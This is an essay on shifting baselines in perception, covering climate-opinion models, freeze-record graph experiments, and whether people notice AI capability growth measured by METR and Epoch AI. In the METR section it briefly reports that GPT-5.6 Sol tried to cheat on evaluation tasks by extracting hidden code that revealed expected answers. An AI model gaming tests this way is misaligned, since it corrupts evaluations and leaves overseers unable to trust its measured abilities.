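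In a discussion of the survey, NASA (2013) noted that the most determined disbelievers made up only 18% of Americans, so most people could still have learned something from a hot summer. Deryugina's results suggest that it was conservatives who did, since only their beliefs changed with the temperature. This can be consistent with Howe and Leiserowitz, because many conservatives are unsure about global warming but do not reject it outright. Liberals may also have had less room to change their answers, since those who already said that the effects had begun were giving the strongest answer available.

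Political differences are much larger than any of these weather effects. WIRED reports that 95% of liberal Democrats were very or somewhat worried about global warming, compared with 32% of conservative Republicans. That 63-point gap is about thirty times the change that Deryugina's estimate implies for six extra warm days in two months, although the two surveys asked different questions. The figure for conservative Republicans had also more than doubled in five years, from 14%, so views can change even among people loyal to a party. Temperature may have little effect on such changes in national opinion. Taylor and colleagues (2014) cite an American study of trends in concern across many polls, which found no effect from weather extremes.

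A moving baseline could give politics more influence over how people remember the weather. If every year felt 1 °C warmer than normal, even a sceptic might find that hard to dismiss. But if most years feel close to normal, people can easily remember them as warm or ordinary depending on whether they expect warming.

### Windows of opportunity for policy

Political scientists use "window of opportunity" to mean a period when a government is unusually likely to act on a problem, often because the public is paying attention to it. Moore and colleagues argue in the Twitter study that experts can do little to advance a policy while the public sees no problem. If people soon stop remarking on unusual temperatures, these windows may be short.

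According to Deryugina, the American public first became concerned about climate change in 1988, after what was then the hottest year on record and a severe drought, but attention soon waned. The Twitter study suggests that if unusual weather kept returning after that, it would do less and less to revive attention.

A short window may be enough if a policy creates supporters who defend it afterwards. In their 2022 review of how climate policy develops, Moore and colleagues give the example of Texas, where early policy helped establish a wind industry that could then lobby against any reversal. But they also note that a small policy change can alarm established companies and lead them to fight the next one.

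Some periods can also favor opponents of climate policy. In the early 2000s the rise in global surface temperature slowed for some years, and many people took this as evidence that climate change had paused. Larson and colleagues write that news coverage and political debate amplified this view and helped arguments against urgent action gain support. They expect that the record warmth of 2023 and 2024 could instead strengthen support for climate policy. But if people's baseline is the weather of two to eight years ago, those two years will raise it between 2025 and 2032, and a return to the long-term trend could feel like cooling.

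How people explain the weather may matter as much as whether they find it strange. Larson and colleagues cite recent evidence that people who attribute extreme weather to climate change are more likely to support climate policies. Someone could regard a 38 °C week in July as normal and still blame climate change for it. The effect of experience on voting can also depend on local politics. One study in the 2022 review found that exposure to wildfires increased pro-environment voting in Democratic areas but not in Republican ones.

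### A model that links weather to policy

No experiment can give one country a moving baseline and another a fixed one, then wait eighty years to see what climate policies they adopt. The 2022 team, which Moore also led, instead built a computer model that connects the climate to public opinion and policy. It repeats the following steps every year:

1. Greenhouse gas emissions raise the global temperature, and random natural variation makes some years warmer or cooler than the trend.
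2. People compare the year's temperature with a baseline. A switch sets this either to the temperature in 1900 or to a weighted average of the previous eight years, with the weights from the Twitter study.
3. People support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. They move between these groups because of social pressure and, in some runs, because of how warm or cool the year seems.
4. Governments change the carbon price in response to public opinion. A setting for "status quo bias" determines how large a majority they need before they act.
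5. The carbon price reduces emissions, first in the richer countries and later elsewhere, and low-carbon technology can become cheaper as people use more of it. The resulting emissions then affect the next year's temperature.

The model also allows for biased assimilation, in which supporters of climate policy give extra weight to warm years and opponents give extra weight to cool ones. This bias matters most with a moving baseline. Suppose that in a decade, seven years feel 0.6 °C warmer than normal and three feel 0.4 °C cooler. The perceived anomalies add up to 3 °C of warmth. But if opponents count the cool years in full and the warm years at only a fifth of their value, their total is 0.84 − 1.2, or −0.36 °C, and they become more certain that the climate isn't warming. Against a fixed baseline, with every year at least 1 °C warmer than normal, the same weighting would still give them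 a total of at least 2 °C of warmth.

The model behaves in much this way. In one set of runs, Moore and colleagues varied only the baseline, the strength of biased assimilation and the influence of weather on opinion. With the fixed baseline, everyone came to support climate policy, however biased they were. With the moving baseline and strong bias, giving weather more influence over opinion left more opponents in 2050, though still only around a tenth of the population. The researchers chose the other settings to show sharp changes in the model's behaviour, so the runs illustrate what could happen and do not estimate what is likely.

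### What the moving baseline changes in 100,000 runs

To estimate likely outcomes, Moore and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times with different settings, each run covering 2020 to 2100. They grouped the runs into five clusters by their policies and emissions. Their main results describe the effect of the baseline switch in terms of these clusters, not as an average difference in warming between runs with the switch on and off.

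| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100, relative to 1880–1910 | Moving baseline among its distinguishing features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | No |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | No |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | No |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Yes |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Yes |

In the "delayed recognition" runs, climate policy increases only gradually after 2040, and emissions peak around 2050. In the "little and late" runs, there is no strong policy until after 2080. The moving baseline is unusually common in both clusters, but so are weak social influence on opinion and governments that are slow to respond to the public. The "little and late" runs also have strong biased assimilation. The extra warming in these clusters therefore cannot be attributed to the baseline alone.

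Most runs with a moving baseline probably avoided these delays. The two delayed clusters contain only 5.4% of all runs. Before calibrating the model, the researchers assumed that the switch was more likely to be on than off. If it was still on in at least half of the final runs, at least 89% of the runs with a moving baseline fell outside those clusters. Most people in the model already supported climate policy in 2020, and they could persuade others regardless of how the weather felt.

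The baseline still made a noticeable difference overall. Moore and colleagues used random forests, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to find which of 22 settings best explained the differences between runs. The baseline switch was among the important ones, along with social influence, the responsiveness of governments and the effectiveness of technology. The ranking shows that the switch helps predict the outcome, but not how much it changes warming in degrees.

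### What the model assumes and what it takes from data

The researchers built the moving baseline into the model, so the results are not further evidence that people have one. Its weights come from American posts about the same week of the year in cold weather, but the model applies them to global average annual temperatures. The alternative setting is also extreme, since no one alive remembers the weather of 1900. Comparing the moving baseline with one fixed in someone's childhood, or with a moving thirty-year one, would show a smaller effect.

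Other parts of the model, including how quickly technology becomes cheaper and how warming affects emissions, are also based partly on measurements. The researchers had only qualitative descriptions of biased assimilation, status quo bias and several other processes, so they had to choose their own equations for these.

They then adjusted the model to match public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020. For opinion, they used a survey that asked whether climate change was a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat. They treated these answers as support for climate policy, neutrality and opposition, respectively. This equates belief with support for policy, but someone can call climate change a major threat and still vote against a carbon tax.

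The comparison with past opinion suggested that people's perception of the weather had only a small effect on their views. But several combinations of settings fitted the data. Opinion might have changed slowly because people mostly talked to others who agreed with them, because they were hard to persuade, or because a moving baseline hid the warming. Seven years of data were not enough to tell these explanations apart.

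In *How to model society's response to climate change*, Moore (2022) says the team would ideally have used long records of opinion, policy and behaviour from around the world, but that such data do not exist. She describes the model as the start of a research agenda.

### Warm decades, cold decades and eruptions

Larson and colleagues used the same model to study how natural swings in temperature could affect emissions. In the original model, 71% of people supported climate policy in 2020, but Larson and colleagues varied the starting share between runs, with values centred on 50%. When opinion is more evenly divided, a few warm or cool years are probably more likely to determine whether governments act.

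They ranked the runs by natural temperature variation from 2025 to 2034 and compared the warmest and coldest tenths with the median of all runs. Support for policy rose faster in the warm runs and more slowly in the cold ones, but the two groups had converged by about 2040. By then the difference had affected policy and technology. The median run reached net-zero emissions in 2087, the warm runs about three years earlier, and the cold runs about three years later.

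Stronger and longer swings had larger effects, and some cold periods changed the date by up to two years more than equally strong warm ones. Larson and colleagues attribute this difference partly to how the model works. Support tends to rise anyway as the climate warms, so a warm period can add only a little to it, while a cold one can still reduce it.

Larson and colleagues also simulated a volcanic eruption in 2030 with the same cooling effect as the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, which caused the "Year Without a Summer". The cooling peaked at about 1 °C over land. In the simulation, support for climate policy fell sharply and took about five years to recover, and the world reached net zero nearly a decade later than in the runs without eruptions.

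One eruption may not account for the whole delay. The temperatures came from simulations of the past thousand years that included other eruptions, which fell in 2023, 2046 and 2098 in the model. The first two could also have reduced support before the world reached net zero. The runs without eruptions used temperatures from different simulations, so other differences in natural variation may also have contributed.

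A moving baseline should make a single cold year less damaging to support in the long run. A year that is 1 °C colder than the trend feels 1 °C colder. But it also lowers the baseline from two to eight years later, which makes those years feel warmer by a combined 1 °C and cancels out the original effect. With a fixed baseline, nothing later offsets the cold year, so it reduces the total warmth that people perceive.

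If a cold year still causes a lasting delay in runs with a moving baseline, another part of the model must be responsible. Opponents may give the cold year more weight than the warmth that seems to follow it. Or governments may put off a policy during the cold years, so that new technology spreads later and takes longer to become cheap. Larson and colleagues emphasise the second kind of delay, in which a brief loss of support has effects long after opinion has recovered.

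Another set of runs used natural temperature variation from individual places instead of the global average. Emissions fell more slowly in runs with larger swings, and a substantial share of the most variable runs did not reach net zero by 2100. Larger swings bring more cool years, which reduce support for policy in the model. Tropical temperatures vary little from year to year, so people there should notice warming more easily than people in the cooler, richer countries that produce more of the emissions.

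However, the model treats the world as a single population and responds only to temperature, not to floods, fires or storms. Larson and colleagues call their results "mechanistic illustrations" and say the delays indicate only the direction and rough size of the effects. The three-year and ten-year figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people and governments react, and no one has observed such a delay in a real country.

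## Can the presentation of data make gradual change visible?

A graph can show eighty winters at once to people who would otherwise compare one winter with only the last few. What they notice may depend on what the graph plots. In Princeton, New Jersey, winters have warmed by about 4 °F since 1970, and Lake Carnegie, which used to freeze solid every year, now rarely has ice thick enough for skating. As a student in Princeton, Grace Liu interviewed longtime residents. She told Grist that they had noticed they could get onto the lake less often, but did not necessarily connect this to climate change. She and three colleagues then tested whether people find warming more striking when they see a record of a lake freezing than when they see a record of temperatures.

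### Two graphs of one town

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told American participants about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Each participant saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. About half saw each year's average winter temperature, and the rest saw whether the lake had frozen completely that year. The researchers call the second kind of data binary because it has only two possible values.

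They made 18 pairs of graphs. Within each pair, the temperatures and the freeze record correlated equally strongly with time. These correlations ranged from 0.1, which is barely a trend, to 0.7. The average temperature and the chance of freezing both changed at a constant rate, so neither graph contained a real jump.

Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 ("not affected at all") to 10 ("extremely affected"). The average was 7.5 among those who saw the freeze record and 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. The freeze group also thought the town's temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they had not seen any temperature data.

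The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the difference in perceived impact as Cohen's *d* of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, here 0.9 points divided by about 2.25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the freeze group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is clear on average, but many people in the temperature group gave higher ratings than many in the freeze group.

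The temperature group's average of 6.6 also means that they had noticed the warming. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a freeze record makes a visible trend more impressive, and weaker evidence that it reveals a trend people would otherwise miss.

The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 440 people. They found it again with 301 people in a version that drew a trend line through the temperatures, so difficulty seeing the trend does not fully explain the temperature group's lower ratings. Another test used real records from five lakes that freeze in some winters but not others. The average rating was 7.8 for the freeze records and 6.7 for winter temperatures at the same places.

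These figures come from the preprint, but two summaries of the published paper, SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* and the British Psychological Society's *Binary presentation of climate data makes people take notice* (2025), give the same main participant numbers. SciCommBites also gives the same average ratings. The figure of 799 in the published abstract includes everyone recruited for the first experiment. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or looked at the graph for under two seconds, 766 remained.

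### Were the trends really equal?

When a temperature record and a freeze record have the same correlation with time, the freeze record reflects somewhat more warming. Suppose Townsville's temperatures have a correlation of 0.47 with time, as in one of the pairs, and the lake freezes whenever a winter is colder than the eighty-year average. If the town warms steadily and the variation around the trend follows a bell curve, the freeze record's correlation with time is only about 0.39, because it leaves out how cold or mild each winter was. For it to reach 0.47, the town would have to warm by about a quarter more relative to its ordinary variation.

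By this estimate, the town shown to the freeze group had warmed somewhat more than the town shown to the temperature group. This may explain some of the difference in ratings, though how much is unclear. Liu and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could check by comparing each freeze graph with temperature graphs that have slightly stronger trends.

The test with real lakes avoids this problem because both graphs describe the same winters. But the researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest freeze trends from a set of 20, without requiring equally strong temperature trends. Some freeze trends look especially strong partly by chance, so choosing the strongest favours the freeze graphs. Choosing lakes at random would make the test fairer.

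### Seeing a jump in a steady trend

Liu and colleagues suspected that a freeze record impresses people partly because it seems to contain a changepoint, where a series shifts abruptly from one level or rate to another. They showed 392 people either a temperature graph or a freeze graph, again with no real jump, and asked whether they saw a changepoint. In the freeze group, 73% said yes, compared with 56% in the temperature group. The freeze group also agreed more closely on the year of the biggest shift.

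The wording of the question may have led more participants to report a changepoint. It defined one as a point with "a pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", which could describe a single freak winter as well as a lasting shift. A participant could have said yes because the lake failed to freeze in 1953, without seeing a jump in the climate. This may be why more than half of the temperature group also said yes.

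People who reported a changepoint gave higher ratings of climate change's impact. In the freeze group, they averaged 7.95, compared with 6.95 for those who saw none or weren't sure. In the temperature group, the averages were 7.21 and 6.53. But among people who reported a changepoint, the freeze group still gave higher ratings than the temperature group, so something besides seeing a changepoint must have mattered.

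These averages allow a rough estimate of how much the illusion contributes to the difference between the groups. The freeze group's ratings were about 0.77 points higher overall. People who saw a changepoint gave ratings about 0.84 points higher than those who didn't, averaged over the two groups, and the share who saw one was 17 percentage points higher in the freeze group. Multiplying 0.84 by 0.17 gives 0.14 points, less than a fifth of the difference. The illusion could contribute more than this if people in the freeze group who said yes also saw a bigger jump, which a yes-or-no question can't measure. It could contribute less if people who were already impressed by the trend were more likely to call it a changepoint.

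The freeze record may also be easier to read, or people may care more about losing a skating season than about a change in temperature. To test the second possibility, the researchers showed 200 people binary graphs of identical data, labeled either "Froze" and "Did not freeze" or "Above 29° F" and "Below 29° F". People responded somewhat differently to the two sets of labels when the trend was unclear, but similarly when it was clear, so the loss of skating doesn't explain the whole effect.

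### Why a yes-or-no record seems to jump

Liu and colleagues built a statistical model to find out whether the illusion comes from a quirk of human vision or from the data. The model assumes that a record contains one changepoint and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible date is:

P(change after year *i*, given the record) ∝ P(change after year *i*) × P(years 1 to *i*, given *θ*₁) × P(later years, given *θ*₂)

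The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely that date seemed beforehand, which the model sets equal for all dates. The other two terms are likelihoods, or how probable the observed years would be under the setting *θ*₁ before the change and *θ*₂ after it. For a lake, each setting is a chance of freezing. For temperatures, it is an average, with normally distributed variation (a bell curve) around it.

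Take ten winters in which the lake froze (1) or did not (0): 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. For a change after year four, the best-fitting chance of freezing is 100% for the first four years, because the lake froze every time. For the last six it is one in six. The likelihood is:

1⁴ × (1/6) × (5/6)⁵ = 0.067

For a change after year two, the lake froze in both earlier years and in three of the eight later ones:

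1² × (3/8)³ × (5/8)⁵ = 0.005

The record is therefore about 13 times as probable if the change came after year four. It is just as probable if the change came after year six, because the lake froze in five of the first six years and in none of the last four.

Ten winter temperatures with a trend of about the same strength might be −3, 0, −2, 0, −1, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 3 °C. Their variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 2.8. The same calculation, using a normal distribution with that variance and the best-fitting averages, spreads the probability more evenly.

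| Change after year | Likelihood of the freeze record | Probability from the freeze record | Probability from the temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.015 | 8.2% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 0.067 | 36.2% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 3.6% | 21.8% |
| 6 | 0.067 | 36.2% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 0.015 | 8.2% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 0.005 | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 9 | 0.002 | 1.1% | 9.9% |

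Two dates account for 72% of the probability in the freeze record, compared with about 36% for the two most likely dates in the temperature record.

The difference arises because a normal distribution has a separate variance parameter. With a variance of 2.8, a winter 2 °C warmer than average is unremarkable, so much of the warming can be fitted as ordinary variation. In this example, the warming itself accounts for over 60% of that variance. If the variance were set to 1, the most likely date in the temperatures would have a probability of 48% instead of 22%.

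A freeze record has no such setting, because the chance of freezing also determines how much the outcomes vary. Four frozen winters in a row have a probability of 1 in 16 if the chance of freezing is 50%, but are certain if it is 100%. The model therefore fits the record much better when a run of frozen winters gets its own period, even if the run resulted from a gradual decline and some luck.

Liu and colleagues ran their model on 30 pairs of steadily changing records and found the same pattern. The model concentrated its probability on fewer dates for the freeze records than for the temperature records. When they reduced the variance in the temperature records, the model produced sharper peaks for those too.

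They call the model optimal, but it is optimal only for someone who already knows that the record contains one abrupt change, because it doesn't allow for gradual change. Suppose the chance of freezing fell in equal steps from 100% in the first year to 0% in the last. The ten-winter record would then have a likelihood of 0.042, which is not far below the 0.067 for the best abrupt change and is above the average for all nine possible dates of an abrupt change. Someone who considered both explanations would have little reason to prefer the jump. The model therefore explains where people will think they see a jump if they look for one, but not why they look for one.

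### Living through the record

The participants saw eight decades of winters in one sitting instead of living through them one a year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest showing people the data in sequence. Their experiments therefore tested how people read graphs, and it is uncertain whether someone who lived through the same winters would notice a jump.

In *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024), participants watched a computer draw 2,000 red or blue rings from a box, one at a time, and could adjust their estimate of the share of blue rings after each draw. The true share rose and fell smoothly. In the second of two experiments, participants who had been told that the contents might change were wrong by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for those who hadn't been told.

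Earlier studies had reported that people keep an estimate for a long time and then change it in a jump. Forsgren and colleagues found that this depended partly on effort. People who had to drag a slider changed their estimate about every 25 draws, while those whose slider followed the mouse changed it every six or seven. So people who see events one at a time don't always update in jumps, and a warning that conditions may be changing helps them keep track. But the experiment is a poor model of how people judge winters, because the rings were drawn a few seconds apart and nobody had to remember one from eight years earlier.

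If people judge ice as they seem to judge temperature, a slow decline in freezing would be hard to notice from year to year. Suppose the chance of the lake freezing falls by one percentage point a year, from 90% to 10% over eighty years. For someone whose baseline is the winters from two to eight years ago, the chance of freezing in those winters was, on average, only five points higher than it is now. A graph of all eighty years would show the frozen winters clustered at one end and the ice-free ones at the other.

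Liu's interviews in Princeton suggest, though, that people may well notice the loss of ice over a lifetime. Liu and colleagues leave open whether people would take longer to get used to a lake that abruptly stopped freezing than to gradual warming.

### Is it honest to use the illusion?

The published paper defends the freeze graph by saying it "does not involve selective data presentation". The graph shows every year, and its trend is equivalent to that of the temperature graph it replaces. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people". In the essay *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey argues that a lake that no longer freezes has crossed a threshold. On this view, the graph shows a real loss that an average temperature leaves out.

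That is a reasonable defence of the higher ratings. Nobody knows the correct rating, from 1 to 10, for how much climate change has affected a fictional town, and the temperature group may have underestimated what losing the ice would mean to people who skate. The belief that the climate changed abruptly in a particular year is harder to defend, because the researchers generated the data with no such change. An accurate graph can still leave most readers with that mistaken belief.

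Someone who wrongly thinks the winters changed suddenly around 1980 might look for a local cause from that year, such as a new power station. They might also assume that winters have settled at a new level, when they are still warming. Jennifer Marlon, a climate communication researcher at Yale, told Grist that binary graphics could convey urgency but tend to lose some of the data's complexity and richness.

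The choice of threshold also affects what people see. With the same warming, a lake in a colder town might still freeze every winter, while one in a milder town might have stopped freezing decades ago. A communicator can therefore make the change appear early or late by choosing which lake, or which pass-or-fail measure of something else, to show. An honest choice would be a threshold that people care about for its own sake, such as ice thick enough to skate on. Showing the temperatures beside it would let readers check whether the trend was steady.

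Dubey goes further in his essay than the experiments do. He praises a chart in *The New York Times* that divides rising temperatures into three coloured segments, which he says prompts viewers to see a sudden shift. The defence of the freeze record is harder to apply to this chart, because a lake either freezes or doesn't, whereas the designer of a divided temperature chart decides where the steps go.

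### Do such displays change what people do?

Dubey told Grist that the study explains the popularity of the climate stripes, a graphic that shows each year as a vertical band, blue for cold and red for warm. He sees the stripes as partly binary, although their shades vary with the temperature. Tests of the stripes give less reason to expect that they change people's attitudes.

*Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 315 British adults about climate change. Some saw the usual climate stripes without labels, some saw a yellow and purple version, and some saw no graph. The stripes had no significant effect on how risky people thought climate change was, how they felt about it or how much public money they would spend on it. People who saw stripes were slightly less willing to act, at 5.7 on a scale of 0 to 10, against 6.2 for those who saw none. This is weak evidence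 that the stripes discourage people, because the analysis was exploratory and a comparison of all three groups found no significant difference.

The stripes did make some people's knowledge less accurate. Among people new to the graphic, those shown it estimated that the world had warmed by 7.5 °C since 1850, while those shown no graph estimated 5.9 °C. The true figure is a little over 1 °C. Dawson and colleagues point out that exaggerating past warming could backfire, since a further 2.5 °C would sound small to someone who thought the world had already warmed by 7 °C.

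In a second study of 315 people, adding dates and temperatures to the graph helped people estimate past warming. About 53% of those who saw the fully labelled graph gave an estimate between 0 and 2 °C, compared with 26% of those who saw no labels. The labels did not change how risky people thought climate change was. But people who gave higher estimates tended to be more willing to act, so correcting overestimates might reduce that willingness. Dawson and colleagues see this as an ethical dilemma for communicators. They recommend giving people accurate figures and explaining the consequences of that much warming.

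No known study has tested whether a freeze graph changes what people believe a week later, or what they do. Liu and colleagues' experiments took about two minutes, and participants gave their ratings right after seeing the graph. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, leaves effects on action to future work.

Research on other climate messages suggests that any such effect would be small. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

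## Would a baseline a few years old hide steady progress in AI?

Moore and colleagues studied comments about temperature, so anyone who applies their result to AI is arguing by analogy. The argument has five steps:

- People judge an AI system against other AI they have known, rather than against a fixed standard such as the work of a skilled professional.
- The AI they compare it with is recent.
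- Newer systems replace the older ones in that comparison within a few years.
- During those years, AI improves too little to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs of using it.
- People aren't alarmed by a technology that always seems about as good as they expected.

The Twitter study supports the steps about which baseline people use and how fast it moves, but only for American weather, so for AI they are assumptions. Measurements of AI systems can test whether the improvement is too small to stand out, and the analogy is doubtful at this step. The step from not noticing to not being alarmed is also incomplete, because people can notice an improvement without finding it alarming. A programmer may be delighted that this year's model is far better than last year's.

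### Getting used to an ability and missing an improvement

Suppose that in 2023 a woman asks a chatbot to write a letter of complaint and is so impressed that she shows it to her friends. By 2026 she uses a chatbot this way every week and never mentions it. Then a new system reads a year of her receipts and completes her tax return, and she tells her friends about that. Her baseline has moved, but it would have hidden this progress from her only if the tax return had seemed ordinary too.

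The Twitter posts show people getting used to cold weeks that keep coming back. The separate claim that people would also miss a continuing trend holds for temperature because the climate warms only slightly in the few years by which their baseline lags. If AI improves much faster relative to its ordinary variation, people could get used to every ability it has and still notice it gaining new ones.

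Getting used to an ability can be a problem even for someone who notices every improvement. If a model can write convincing fraudulent emails, banks and their customers can reduce the danger by, for example, confirming payments over the phone, but it doesn't shrink just because people stop talking about it.

### How much does AI improve in two years?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the researchers behind the measure warned in a January post (METR, 2026) that people often overstate its precision, and that it doesn't show how long a model can work by itself.

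GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in figures that METR (2026) published in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. Between publishing the two figures, METR corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to a March post by METR (2026). The GPT-4 figure predates the correction, but even a 20% change in it would leave the ratio between about 170 and 260.

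A two-year-old baseline would have been enough to show this whole gain. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4 was still the most capable model in early February 2024, so anyone who compared Opus 4.6 with the best AI of two years before was comparing 12 hours with 3.5 minutes. The older years of a two-to-eight-year baseline would make the gain look even larger, since most people had never used a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

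Newer figures are less certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for these figures. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that this update puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. That account is third-hand and the update uses some longer tasks, so it can be compared only roughly with the older figures. A 40-hour week would be nearly 700 times GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

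Software tasks are only part of what people use AI for. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader and combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but says a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that it rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before.

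These figures can be used to calculate the ratio that determined whether people would notice warming, which is the growth over the baseline's lag divided by the ordinary variation. In Epoch AI's data, the models that set records since September 2024 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around the trend line. With a baseline exactly two years old, the growth is 28 points and the variation is 1.2 × √2, or about 1.7 points, so the ratio is over 16. It was under 0.6 in the invented town that warmed by 0.06 °C a year. Progress on the index would be as hard to notice as the town's warming if people's baseline were about 25 days old.

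The weather result therefore doesn't transfer directly to AI. People who judged AI by the standards of two or more years ago would see large progress every year. They would also see it speed up. If the pace rose from 8 to 15 points a year, the gap between current AI and a two-year-old baseline would grow from 16 points to 30.

### A baseline that resets with each release

People might miss this progress if they compared each new model only with the one before it. From February 2024 to June 2026, a new model took the lead on the index 17 times and typically kept it for about seven weeks. The top score rose by 36 points in total, or about 2 points each time. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 2-point gain would mean a model could handle tasks about a third longer.

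Even Epoch AI can't reliably detect a difference of 2 points. Its 90% confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the last of these leaders, is more than 6 points wide. Fable 5 scores slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of the data and slightly below it in another.

An impression from trying each model on a few tasks must be less precise than a score based on 50 benchmarks. Suppose people's impressions of a model's score have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. This table uses the edition in which Fable 5 took the lead, and shows how many people would think it no better than an earlier leader.

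| Model compared with Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5's lead in points | People who would think Fable 5 no better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, released 47 days earlier | 0.8 | 46% |
| o3, the leader one year earlier | 15.4 | 1–2% |
| GPT-4o, the leader two years earlier | 33.7 | Almost none |
| GPT-4, the leader three years earlier | 36.3 | Almost none |

People comparing Fable 5 with the previous leading model would do little better than chance at picking the better one, but nearly everyone would notice the improvement over a year-old baseline. A moving baseline would therefore have to move many times faster than the one for weather to hide progress in AI.

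The way companies and journalists present new models may encourage such a baseline. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work than GPT-6 Astra, which was about eleven weeks old, and 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The article doesn't compare the new model with anything from 2025 or earlier. That makes sense for readers deciding which product to buy, but it shows little of the trend.

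The same model can look like a small step or a large one, depending on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points higher than o3-pro, the leader it replaced after 58 days, but about 24 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI compared GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 with GPT-4's gains over GPT-3 and found dramatic improvements both times on the benchmarks that mattered in each period.

People who reset their baseline with each release could also miss an acceleration. If progress became twice as fast and companies released models twice as often, each new model would improve on the last by the same small amount as before.

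### Where AI differs from the weather

Everyone in a county gets the same cold week, but people mostly learn what AI can do by using it. A man who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up on it may still think that AI invents facts and can't do arithmetic. He has missed three years of progress because he hasn't seen the newer systems, not because his baseline moved, and he might be astonished if he tried one. This weakens the analogy with weather, even though he overlooks the progress just as someone with a shifted baseline would. He needs a demonstration of a newer system, while someone whose baseline has moved needs a reminder of what older systems were like.

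The public also can't see some AI at all, because companies use models internally before releasing them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by TheZvi, discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to the commentary, the speedup is clear only when the data include unreleased models. Someone who remembered every public model perfectly could therefore still miss it.

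AI's performance in people's everyday work may also improve more slowly than benchmarks suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support his claim about task length. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says the company's coding agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So the tasks they complete half the time would take a person a few hours at most, far less than a working week. But the same agents succeeded at only 23% of such tasks in March, so OpenAI's researchers had a large improvement to notice within a year.

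AI's unevenness also supports the analogy. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Someone who asks AI for different things from day to day will therefore see a mix of successes and failures, much as a warming town still has cold weeks.

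This variation can hide a large gain from one person. On tasks of four to eight hours, the agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Suppose a researcher gave them ten such tasks in March and ten similar ones after the improvement. If the outcomes were independent, there would be an 18% chance that the agents did no better on the second ten than on the first. The company's overall figures show the gain because they average over many tasks, just as a national temperature record shows warming more clearly than one town's weather.

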